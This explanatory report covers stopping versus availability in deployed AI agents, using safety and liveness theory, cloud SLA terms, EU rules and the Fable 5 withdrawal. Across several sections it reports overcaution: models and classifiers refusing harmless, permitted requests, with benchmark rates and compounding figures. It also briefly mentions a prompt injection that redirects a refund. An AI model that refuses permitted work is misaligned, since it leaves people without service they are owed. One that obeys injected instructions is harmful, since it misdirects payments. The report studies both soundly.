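# Safe halting and availability guarantees in deployed AI agents

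## What it means for an agent to stop and for a service to be available

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. *AutoSpec* (2026), a paper on safety rules for agents, describes an agent as a language model, a set of tools, and a loop that keeps choosing and running tools according to the model's output. The loop makes an agent more useful than a chatbot but also more dangerous, because a mistake can delete a folder instead of just producing bad text. Since the model's output is partly random, this can happen even when the user asked for something harmless.

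Developers build agents that stop. A *stop* is any event in which an agent does not continue a task for a safety reason, whoever causes it. Companies promote stops as safety features, and many of them are. But a stop leaves the customer without an answer, and the company that runs the agent may have signed a service level agreement (SLA), a contract that promises a measured level of service. The safety team can therefore be right to count a stop as a success while the customer is right to count it as a failure.

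To keep the terms distinct, this report uses an invented example of an online shop whose agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day. For each request, the agent reads the order, checks it against the shop's rules, issues the payment and emails the customer. A few staff members handle the cases it cannot settle.

### Five kinds of stop

The refund agent can stop in five ways, which differ mainly in who makes the decision.

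| Kind of stop | Who decides | What the customer sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model refusal | The language model, as it composes its answer | A message that declines the request, often with a reason |
| Classifier block | A safety classifier: a separate automated system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful | A stock error message, or an answer that breaks off |
| Quitting | The agent, after it has begun the task | A notice that the task is unfinished, perhaps with some steps already done |
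| Escalation | The agent decides to ask; a member of staff decides the case | A wait, then an answer |
| External stop | The shop, the company that provides the model, or a government | A notice that the service is down, or silence |

*Refusal* covers both model refusals and classifier blocks, but the two can go wrong in different ways. Suppose the shop sells rat poison, and a customer writes to complain that the product killed nothing. A language model given the whole order has a good chance of understanding the complaint. A classifier that reads only the message has less context, and if it belongs to the model's provider, the shop may be unable to adjust it.

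How much an escalation disrupts service depends almost entirely on how quickly staff respond. The customer may never notice if someone answers within a minute, but if nobody is on shift until Monday, the escalation might as well have been a refusal. A server crash is not a stop in this sense, because it does not happen for a safety reason, though a customer who sees an error message cannot tell the difference.

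Any of the five can be a mistake. A *false stop* is one where carrying on would have been safe and wanted. If the shop's safeguards wrongly stop 1% of its 10,000 daily requests, 100 customers a day wait for money the shop owes them, and the staff have 100 more cases to read. A *missed stop* is a case where the agent should have stopped but carried on. For example, a customer's message might contain an instruction to send the refund to a stranger's account, and the agent follows it. One such payment is a small loss. But if the trick works once, it will probably work again, and with so many requests a day a fraudster can repeat it many times before anyone looks at the accounts.

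### Availability, reliability and safety

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard engineering definitions. It defines *availability* as readiness for correct service, *reliability* as continuity of correct service, and *safety* as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment.

Availability and reliability are nearly the same for short tasks, but they differ for long ones. An agent that goes down for one second in every hour is available 99.97% of the time, but if its tasks take two hours each, every one of them will be interrupted. Agents are moving towards longer tasks, so an uptime percentage is less useful to their users than it was to the users of a website.

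Both definitions depend on the phrase "correct service", which Avižienis and colleagues define as service that implements the system's function. A server that promptly returns wrong answers is therefore failing. Whether a stop reduces availability also depends on the agent's function. If the refund agent's function is to pay valid requests and decline the others, declining a fraudulent request is correct service and does not reduce availability, but declining a valid one is a service failure, even though every machine is running. Someone has to judge which of the two happened, and Avižienis and colleagues concede in their 2004 paper that failures "can be subjective and disputable", partly because the written specification may be wrong.

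The same paper distinguishes an *outage*, a period of incorrect or absent service resulting from a failure, from a *shutdown*, an intentional halt by someone with the authority to order it. An external stop by the shop is a shutdown. A refusal fits neither term well, because the developers intended the model to refuse some requests, but nobody with authority ordered it to refuse this one.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as successful and reliable behaviour when an AI system finds that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or passes the case to a person instead of inventing a conclusion. They also list late escalation among the ways an agent's working loop can fail. Their view seems right when the agent has a good reason to stop, but it doesn't help a customer whose order is clear and whose refund is still waiting for a reviewer.

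Availability is also part of computer security, along with confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure of information) and integrity (no unauthorised alteration of the system). Avižienis and colleagues specify that security requires "availability for authorized actions only", so an agent that turns away a thief is no less available. But an attacker who makes the agent refuse honest customers has attacked the shop's security, just as one who steals its customer list has. They also name availability and safety as attributes that can conflict, so designers have to trade one against the other.

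### Why doing nothing is safe

The plainest account of that conflict comes from the theory of programming. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) argued that proving the correctness of a program with several processes running at once requires proving two types of property. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) wrote that safety concerns what a program is allowed to do, and liveness what it must eventually do.

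(This "safety" is narrower than the everyday word and also wider. It has no necessary connection with harm. "Never write an email in capital letters" is a safety property.)

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the definition of liveness that computer scientists now use, along with a formal definition of safety. It represents a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, in which a program that has ended repeats its last state forever. A property P is a set of such runs.

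- P is a safety property if every run outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. The bad thing has happened at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards repairs it.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that the whole run αβ lies in P. However long the good thing has failed to come, it still might.

"Never pay the same order twice" is a safety property of the refund agent, and a second payment permanently violates it. "Every valid request eventually gets its refund" is a liveness property, of a type that Alpern and Schneider call guaranteed service. A month's delay does not violate it, because the refund could still arrive.

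They also proved that every property is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property. For example, the shop's most natural requirement, "pay each valid request exactly once", combines "never pay it more than once", which is safety, with "eventually pay it at least once", which is liveness. A specification that contains only the safety half is incomplete, because an agent that never pays would satisfy it.

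An agent that does nothing has the run s₀s₀s₀…, staying in its starting state for ever. To break a rule of the form "never do X", a run needs a finite beginning in which the agent does X, and this run has none. The idle agent therefore obeys every such rule, but it fails guaranteed service from the first valid request onwards. Hillel Wayne makes the same point in the software newsletter Computer Things, where he writes that a system that just sits there never does anything bad or good.

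Schneider (2000) argues in *Enforceable Security Policies* that removing possible behaviours from a program can never make it violate a safety property. A stricter policy therefore still enforces the original one, even if it permits nothing, but Schneider warns that it may also forbid acceptable behaviour. Likewise, adding a rule that makes an agent stop cannot increase the number of forbidden actions it takes. If a developer measures only forbidden actions, an agent that is switched off will score at least as well as any other.

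Some researchers who test agents measure both safety and usefulness. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a study of agents that quit risky tasks, scores each run on safety and on how well the agent accomplished what the user wanted. An idle agent would do well on the first score and badly on the second. Work on guarantees tends to focus more on safety, at least at first. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) presents a design in which a supervising agent checks every change of state against fixed rules, but the paper leaves liveness to a follow-up.

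### What a safeguard that halts can promise

An idle agent obeys every rule against doing things, but it can still violate other safety properties. Suppose the shop promises a reply within 24 hours. Once 24 hours have passed without a reply, nothing can repair the breach, so by the formal definition this promise is a safety property, and an idle agent breaks it. Schneider notes that, for availability in general, a guarantee that nobody waits for ever is not a safety property, but it becomes one if it sets a fixed maximum wait.

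The shop cannot enforce the deadline as it enforces its rule against double payments, with a monitor that halts the agent just before a violation, because halting the agent does not stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by dividing events into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe. A monitor can prevent a payment but not a tick of the clock. In the paper's example, a delivery must follow every request within three units of time. Three ticks after a request, the rule is still unbroken, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene. If there is still no delivery, the fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick.

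A safeguard that works by stopping things can guarantee that certain payments never go out, but not that anyone gets an answer. The answer has to come from somewhere else, such as a second model or a member of staff, which the shop has to pay for separately.

Basin and colleagues also require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning it prevents every run that violates the policy, and *transparent*, meaning it never ends a run that complies. These requirements are close to "no missed stops" and "no false stops". In their setting, a monitor can meet both if the policy is enforceable, because the policy determines whether each action is allowed. "Never pay the same order twice" is such a policy. But to follow "Never help a fraudster", an agent has to guess who the fraudsters are, and if it is more suspicious, it will usually catch more fraudsters but also more honest customers. Much of the difficulty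 with AI agents comes from rules that require this kind of guess.

### Safe states

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. If stopping brings the system to a safe state, the only drawback is that the work does not get done.

Rushby (1993) gives an example from nuclear power in *Critical System Properties*. A protection program compares several measurements in a reactor with their limits, marks those over the limit as "tripped", and shuts the reactor down if certain combinations have tripped. The obvious design starts with everything untripped and marks the bad readings one by one. If that program stalls halfway, it may never reach a dangerous reading, and the reactor keeps running. The better design starts with everything tripped and clears a reading only after finding it below its limit. If this version stalls, the plant may shut down unnecessarily,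 which in Rushby's terms makes the program unreliable but not unsafe.

A *fail-safe* system can respond to a fault by stopping, because it has a safe state to go to. A *fail-operational* system has to keep working after a fault, because it has no safe state within reach. Vardanega says in the lecture slides *Real-time systems* (2010) that in many respects the only safe airplane is one that never takes off. Once an airplane is in the air, switching off its flight controls is about the worst thing a computer could do, and Rushby cites flight control as the classic case with no safe alternative to normal service. Many systems fall in between. Engineers write "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe" for a system that must stay fully operational through two failures and may go to a safe state at the third.

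The refund agent is fail-safe, with conditions. In its safe state, no payment is half finished and every open request sits in a queue that the staff can see. Cutting the power may not produce that state. If the agent halts after sending a payment but before recording it, the next run may pay the same customer again, so stopping the agent can lead to the violation it was supposed to prevent. The safe state also gets worse the longer the agent is stopped. After an hour, about 400 requests are waiting, and few customers will mind. After three days, the queue holds 30,000, far more than a few staff can clear, and some customers will have gone to their banks to get the money back.

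## How contracts and laws count a stop

Most companies that use an AI agent rent the language model behind it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The API provider may promise a certain level of uptime. Whether a stop breaks that promise depends on how the contract defines a failure.

Contracts usually classify a stop by its status code, the three-digit number at the start of every reply in HTTP, the protocol of the web. A code in the 200s means the request succeeded, one in the 400s means there was a problem with the request, and one in the 500s means the server failed. The code a provider attaches to a refusal therefore largely determines whether the customer has a claim.

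### What the current agreements measure

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several companies through its Bedrock service. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) defines an error as any request that returns a 500 code. AWS calculates the percentage of requests without an error in each 5-minute interval, then averages those percentages over the month. If the average in a region falls below 99.9%, the customer can claim a credit of 10% of that month's charges. The credit rises to 25% below 99.0% and to 100% below 95.0%.

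Averaging intervals instead of requests can make a failure look smaller, because an interval in which the customer sends nothing counts as fully available. Suppose the refund agent works eight hours a day, and Bedrock fails for one whole working day. The shop loses a thirtieth of the month's requests, about 3.3%. But the failure covers only 96 of the month's 8,640 intervals, so the score drops by 1.1 points, to 98.9%.

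Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, last modified in May 2026, sets an uptime target of 99.5% for Gemini models. Google calls this figure a service level objective (SLO), the usual engineering term for the target value of one measured quantity. Any response code in the 500s is an error, but Google counts time as downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests fail for at least five minutes in a row. Credits range from 10% to 50% of the monthly bill.

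In its *Service Level Agreement for Microsoft Online Services*, Microsoft (2025) promises 99.9% availability for the AI models it sells directly through Azure. It calculates availability by averaging the error rate for each minute, which is the share of requests that return an error code, and subtracting that average from 100%. A minute without requests has an error rate of zero. Customers receive a 10% credit if availability falls below 99.9% and the maximum credit of 25% if it falls below 99%.

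An objective's *error budget* is the amount of failure it allows. In a 30-day month, a 99.9% objective allows 43 minutes of complete failure, and a 99.5% objective allows 3.6 hours.

The companies that make the leading models promise less to the general public. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers 99.9% uptime, but only to enterprise customers who buy capacity in advance for at least 30 days. It does not define downtime. It also promises a minimum speed, such as more than 50 tokens (pieces of text) per second for GPT-5.4. Customers who pay by the request can buy faster processing, but OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* states that GPT-6 Astra has no latency SLA (a contractual promise about speed) in that mode. For earlier models, some enterprise agreements provide credits when OpenAI misses its speed targets.

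Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers its ordinary API customers "best-effort availability", with no percentage attached, according to its *Service tiers*. It no longer sells its Priority Tier, which had a 99.5% target, and the remaining commitments do not cover its newer models. According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported about 99.05% availability for the Claude API over the 90 days to late April 2026, which amounts to about 20 hours of disruption. A month at that level would earn a 10% credit under the AWS, Google or Microsoft tables, but Anthropic's ordinary API customers have no promised figure to compare it with.

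All of these agreements cover models. An agreement for agents, such as the *Standard Service Level Agreement for AI Agents* from commercetools, which sells software to online retailers, is closer to what the refund shop would want. It commits the company to 99.0% availability, which allows up to 7.2 hours of failure in a 30-day month. An agent counts as available if it accepts a well-formed request and returns a correctly formatted reply with no 5xx status code. The company states that availability "does not cover output correctness, task success, or latency". The agreement also excludes changes in the behaviour or output of other companies' language models.

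So if the refund agent replied in the correct format that it could not help, commercetools could count the reply as available service. The exclusion is understandable, since commercetools does not control the model and cannot promise that it will behave consistently. But the shop doesn't control the model either, and it is further removed than commercetools from the people who do.

Even with a valid claim, a customer of AWS, Google or Microsoft can get only credits, and has to request them and supply the evidence. AWS requires logs that document the errors and the words "SLA Credit Request" in the subject line. Microsoft rules out any compensation for lost revenue.

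The three companies also exclude many stops that they order themselves. AWS does not count unavailability caused by suspending a customer's right to use Bedrock, Google excludes errors caused by abuse of the service, and Microsoft excludes errors caused by slowing down accounts it suspects of abuse. AWS also excludes downtime from underlying software that makes a model crash repeatedly or leaves it inoperable, though a customer might expect such failures to be a large part of what the agreement covers.

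### Refusals that count as successes

Several Claude models come with safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, says the customer then receives "a normal response, not an error". The response has the code 200, which means success. Its stop reason field, which normally records why the model finished writing, contains the word "refusal". Another field usually names the policy area, such as cyber harm or biological harm.

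There are sensible technical reasons for this. The server received the request, processed it and reached a decision, so it did not fail. A 500 error would also mislead the customer's software, since many programs respond to server errors by resending the request.

The drawback is that ordinary monitoring does not detect the refusals. Web service teams typically track the share of requests that return errors and set an alarm for when it rises. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based only on error rates won't surface refusals, and tells developers to track them separately. Error rates also miss refusals in large jobs submitted as a batch, where a refused item comes back marked "succeeded".

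Even a team that checks for the refusal label will miss some refusals, because the label comes from the classifiers. If the model itself declines, the reply is ordinary text, and a program would have to read it to detect the refusal. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running whole agents, the session goes idle after a refusal, and the stop reason can be the same as for a normal end of turn, so the developer has to check a second field to find out what happened.

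Azure, by contrast, returns a 400 error when its content filter blocks a prompt. When the filter catches the answer instead, Azure labels the reply as filtered. Error monitoring can therefore detect a blocked prompt if it tracks 400s as well as 500s.

A blocked prompt on Azure might count against Microsoft's uptime. Microsoft's agreement defines an error code as a sign that an operation has failed, "such as" a code in the 500s, so other codes might also count. The agreement explicitly excludes codes in the 400s for Purview, a different product, but not for AI models. A customer whose harmless prompts were blocked could argue that each one was a failed operation. Microsoft could reply that the agreement excludes faulty input and use that violates its policies, and the two would then have to settle whether the prompts were harmless.

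#### Who pays for a refusal

Anthropic charges for some refusals and not for others. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and for whatever the model has already written, although Anthropic tells developers to discard that text as incomplete. If the refusal comes before any output, the charge depends on the policy area:

| Reason for the refusal | Does the customer pay if there is no output? |
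| --- | --- |
| Possible cyber harm | No |
| Another part of the usage policy, or no named area | No |
| Possible biological harm | Yes |
| Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| A request that the model reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |

Anthropic says it charges "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". Without the charge, someone who tries thousands of versions of a forbidden prompt would pay nothing for the ones that fail. Anthropic charges in the areas where, as of September 2026, it measures few false positives (cases where a classifier stops a request by mistake), and says the list of areas may change as it keeps measuring.

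This seems a fair way to divide the cost, since customers as a group pay least where the classifiers make the most mistakes. But Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial work in the life sciences can set off the biological classifier, and a biologist whose work does so still pays for the false stop. Refused requests also count towards the customer's rate limit, the cap on requests in a given time, whether or not Anthropic charges for them.

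### One bad day under three agreements

Suppose a service gets the same number of requests every minute of a 30-day month. The table shows how four kinds of trouble would affect its uptime score, and what credit the customer could claim.

| What happens | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every request returns a 500 error for one day | 96.7%, 25% credit | 96.7%, 25% credit | 96.7%, 25% credit |
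| 4% of requests return a 500 error all month | 96.0%, 25% credit | 100%, no credit | 96.0%, 25% credit |
| Every request returns a 500 error for four minutes in each hour | 93.3%, 100% credit | 100%, no credit | 93.3%, 25% credit |
| The model refuses every request for one day, with a 200 code | 100%, no credit | 100%, no credit | 100%, no credit |

The middle rows show how much the outcome depends on the details of the contract. A service that fails for four minutes in each hour is down for 48 hours over the month. AWS would credit the customer for the whole bill, while Google would record 100% uptime because no interruption lasts five minutes.

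The day of errors in the first row takes the service down for one day in 30, so the score is 29/30, or 96.7%. The day of refusals in the last row scores 100% everywhere. The refund shop's customers could not tell these two days apart, since on both days 10,000 people ask for their money and none gets it. If the shop pays a cent in model charges for each refund, its monthly bill is $3,000. It gets a $750 credit for the day of errors but no credit for the day of refusals.

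A whole day of refusals is plausible. Anthropic charges for refusals in some areas, including requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and it says a common cause of these is a field called "reasoning" in a form that the model fills in. A developer at the shop might well add such a field so that staff can see why the agent approved each refund. If the classifier flagged the field, it could flag every request from then on, because every request would contain the same form. The shop would pay for the refusals, and its error monitoring would show no errors that day.

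A provider has good reasons not to pay credits for refusals. Many refusals are correct, and if every refusal earned a credit, an attacker could collect credits by sending harmful prompts. To pay only for mistaken refusals, the provider would have to judge each case while the customer argued for a different answer. Credits for refusals would also give the provider a financial reason to loosen its safeguards. These arguments are strongest against paying for each refusal separately, and weaker against reporting how often refusals occur or paying when the refusal rate for a customer's unchanged, harmless traffic suddenly jumps.

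The same gap exists for other changes in how a model behaves. Dawson, a software consultant, describes in *Your Cloud AI SLA Tells You Less Than You Think* how providers alter a model, its default settings or its safety thresholds without any outage. An agent that worked last week then works less well, but in Dawson's words "the SLA clock is not running". Redress Compliance, a software contract consultancy, also lists declining model quality, model retirement and throttling at high load as problems that Microsoft's agreement does not cover.

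### A buyer who has promised completed tasks

Suppose a company runs refund agents for many shops and promises each shop that 99% of valid refunds will go out within 24 hours. The company is selling completed tasks, although what it buys from an API is replies.

Some of the difference comes from multiplying success rates across calls. If a refund takes five calls to the model, and each call independently succeeds 99.9% of the time, all five succeed 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). At 99.5% per call, this falls to 97.5%, and at 99.0% to 95.1%, well short of what the company has promised. In practice these estimates are too low, because server errors tend to come in bursts and an agent can try again a few minutes later. Most of the refunds that fail at first would still go out within the day.

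Retrying helps much less with refusals. Anthropic tells developers that sending a refused request to the same model usually results in another refusal, so it offers ways to retry on a different one. If the safeguards wrongly stop 1% of valid refunds and nobody handles those cases, the company has used its entire allowance of failures even if no server goes down. It then owes the shops whatever it promised them, but has no claim against its own supplier.

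The company therefore has to handle false refusals itself, by using a second model, using staff, or promising the shops less. It also has to count refusals itself, because the supplier's uptime figure and error rate will not include them. Dawson suggests that buyers ask to fix the model version they use, and ask how much notice they will get of changes and whether credits cover requests wasted on a degraded model. He expects that most providers will not have satisfying answers, and doubts that even the largest customers can negotiate much.

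### Laws that require a stop and laws that require continuity

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess whether someone is creditworthy. A shop's refund agent would probably not be high-risk, but a bank's lending agent could be.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires among other things that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Cutting an agent off in the middle of a payment may not leave it in a safe state.

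Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve resilience but doesn't make any particular plan compulsory. Article 15 comes closer than Article 14 to addressing what happens after something goes wrong, but its requirements cover the AI system and not the customer who is waiting for a loan.

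Neither article applied immediately when the Act entered into force in August 2024. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), the requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU had not formally adopted the postponement when the paper appeared in July 2026.

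Financial regulators, by contrast, want services to keep running. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to manage the risks of the technology they depend on, test their resilience, report incidents and oversee their suppliers. An AI system that supports a financial service counts as part of that technology. In the United Kingdom, firms must identify their important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, the greatest disruption, in duration or extent, that they could tolerate. They must show that they can stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios.

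| Rule | What it applies to | What it requires | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | A person can halt the system in a safe state | December 2027 or August 2028, under the provisional agreement |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Accuracy, security and resilience to faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans | The same dates |
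| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Management and testing of technology risk, including risk from suppliers | Since January 2025 |
| UK impact tolerances | Financial firms in the UK | Disruption to each important service stays within a set limit | In full since 2025 |

A bank can comply with all four. The AI Act concerns the system, while the resilience rules concern the service it supports, so a bank can switch off a lending agent as long as it still decides loans some other way. Stopping the agent conflicts with continuity only if the bank has no other way to provide the service. Shelby argues that this happens more easily than firms admit. They tend to name human staff as the backup for an AI system, but those staff can't take over once the firm has cut their jobs or let their skills lapse.

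Under the resilience rules, a bank may also have to answer to its regulator for a disruption that its supplier's uptime figure does not reflect. If the model behind the lending agent refuses every application for a day, the supplier's uptime is still 100%, but the bank's customers cannot get loans. That is a disruption to the service, whatever status code the model returned.

#### A tolerance for wrong answers

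An impact tolerance that a firm sets only in hours can also miss failures. Shelby describes a lender that gradually moves into a new group of customers. Its credit model keeps scoring every application on time, and every measure of availability stays normal, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well. The lender never breaches its tolerance because the service never goes down.

Shelby proposes that firms extend their impact tolerances to cover correctness as well as availability. A firm would decide in advance how wrong a model can be before it counts as having failed. The firm would monitor the model's input data for changes, regularly test the model on cases with known answers, and switch to its backup when correctness falls below the threshold.

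The proposal is about bad decisions in general, which would include many refusals. A false refusal is a wrong answer that arrives on time and in the expected format. A bank could send its lending agent a few hundred valid test applications a day and treat the agent as failed if it refused more than, say, 2% of them. The bank would then catch the day of refusals within hours.

The main difficulty is choosing the threshold and measuring against it. Shelby illustrates the wider framework with three invented cases but has not tried it in a firm. Shelby also admits that monitoring is considerably harder when a firm uses a model through someone else's API, where the version may change without notice. Most firms use the leading models this way. Test applications solve part of the problem, because the bank needs to see only the answers, but they will not reveal types of false refusal that the bank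 did not think to test.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A stop can come from someone other than the customer or the provider, as it did from the US government in June 2026. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, according to iGeeksBlog's *Claude Fable 5 is returning after US export controls are lifted*. It was the first widely available model in Anthropic's most capable class. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a much smaller group.

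At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive, a government order restricting who may receive a technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check its users.

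Customers lost two models without notice, but Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. People could choose a different model from a menu, but a company's software that called Fable 5 by name could be interrupted until someone changed it. If the refund agent had depended on Fable 5 and nobody had checked it until 9 a.m. on Monday, about 26,500 requests would have been waiting.

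A company can quickly change which model its software calls, but it may need to review the replacement first. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular AI model. It advised companies to find every tool that might call the two models, including software set to adopt the newest model automatically. It also advised them to check, before switching, whether their promises to customers, data-handling rules or testing procedures required a review of the replacement.

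On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1, nearly nineteen days after the order. Customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait longer, with no fixed date. Anthropic included Fable 5 in most subscriptions through July 7, later extended to July 12, for up to half of the weekly usage limit. It charged separately for further use.

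Whether this was a false stop depends on which side one believes. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that could help people find flaws in software. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic also updated its safeguards before the model returned, so the government could say the pause had achieved something. Neither side has shown that leaving the model running would have caused harm.

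Anthropic offered refunds. Customers had until June 20 to claim one, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026). The government lifted the controls ten days later, so customers had to decide without knowing whether the model would return that month.

The cloud companies' agreements would have given customers little help. AWS counts only requests to models available on Bedrock, which excludes withdrawn models. If it had counted requests for Fable 5, and every one had returned a 500 error from the moment of the order to the end of June, the month's uptime would have been about 39%, low enough for a full credit under the AWS table. Even then, a customer who stopped sending requests would have had 100% uptime for the rest of the month. AWS and Google also exclude causes beyond their reasonable control, and Microsoft's list of such causes includes "government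 action".

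## How often models and classifiers refuse harmless requests

On most days, false refusals are isolated cases among thousands of requests that go through. How often they occur depends first on a threshold the developer chooses.

### Choosing a threshold

A safety classifier typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful and blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier miss fewer harmful requests but block more harmless ones that look suspicious, and raising it does the opposite. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer needs a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A language model that refuses requests itself has no adjustable threshold, but its training gives it some level of caution, which involves the same tradeoff.

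The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful, a false stop costs F and a missed stop costs M. Blocking the request costs (1 − p)F on average and letting it through costs pM, so blocking is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > F / M.

If a false stop costs the refund shop $5 in staff time and a fraudulent refund costs it $100, the shop should block a request when the chance of fraud is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If a missed stop is a million times worse than a false one, as it might be when the request could help someone make a biological weapon, the same rule would block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. That could include most requests on a subject. People who disagree about over-refusal often disagree about how bad each kind of error is, and sometimes about how likely a request is to be harmful.

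### Why most blocks are mistakes

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, which makes even an accurate classifier wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests:

| | Blocked | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

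The classifier blocks 101 harmless requests for each harmful one, so the chance that a blocked request is harmful is just under 1%. That is well below the 5% the refund shop needs to justify a block. On the shop's figures, the false blocks cost about $50,000 and the right ones save $9,900, so the shop would do better without the classifier. If a request might help someone build a biological weapon, a 1% chance of harm would be far more than enough to justify blocking it.

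Catching every harmful request would barely change the ratio of false blocks to correct ones, but cutting the false-block rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to about 10 to 1. Developers who want to annoy fewer customers therefore have to work mainly on reducing false blocks, even though the classifier exists to catch harmful requests.

The base rate of harmful requests varies. They are presumably more common among questions about growing viruses than among questions about refunds, and an attacker who resends a forbidden prompt a thousand times also raises the rate. A classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests on a test set may catch fewer in practice, because real attackers disguise what they want.

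### Tests that count refusals of harmless prompts

Researchers began measuring over-refusal systematically when chatbots started refusing questions merely because they contained alarming words. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, which has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe counterparts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. One safe prompt asks how to kill, or stop, a Python process. The researchers classified each reply as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts when it ran with its standard instructions, while GPT-4 fully refused about 6%.

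*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harmless prompts that sound harmful. One language model writes harmful requests and rewrites them into this form, and other models filter out any that are still harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, with a harder subset of about 1,000, plus 600 toxic prompts as a check. The score is the share of prompts a model refuses. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. One would expect this if developers at the time were mostly moving the threshold for refusing, and not getting much better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

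Recent models do much better on questions of this kind. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the areas its usage policy covers, and placed the later Claude Opus 5 among the lowest of any recent model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics in testing, but it has looser safeguards than the version most customers use.

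Classifiers can add many refusals to the model's own. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test published online, compared Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.8 on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic exams. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 (36%). For Claude at least, over-refusal now seems to come from the classifiers around the model rather than from the model itself.

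### How false stops add up over a long task

*XSTest* and *OR-Bench* test models on one prompt at a time. An agent may make many calls in a task, and a single false stop can interrupt the work, so the risk grows with each call, as it does with server errors. If each call has a false-stop rate f and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false stop in n calls is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

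| False-stop rate per call | Task of 5 calls | Task of 50 calls | Task of 200 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

If 0.1% of calls are falsely stopped, a refund that takes five calls is rarely interrupted, but a programming task that takes 200 calls is interrupted 18% of the time. To interrupt fewer than 1% of these longer tasks, the false-stop rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000 calls.

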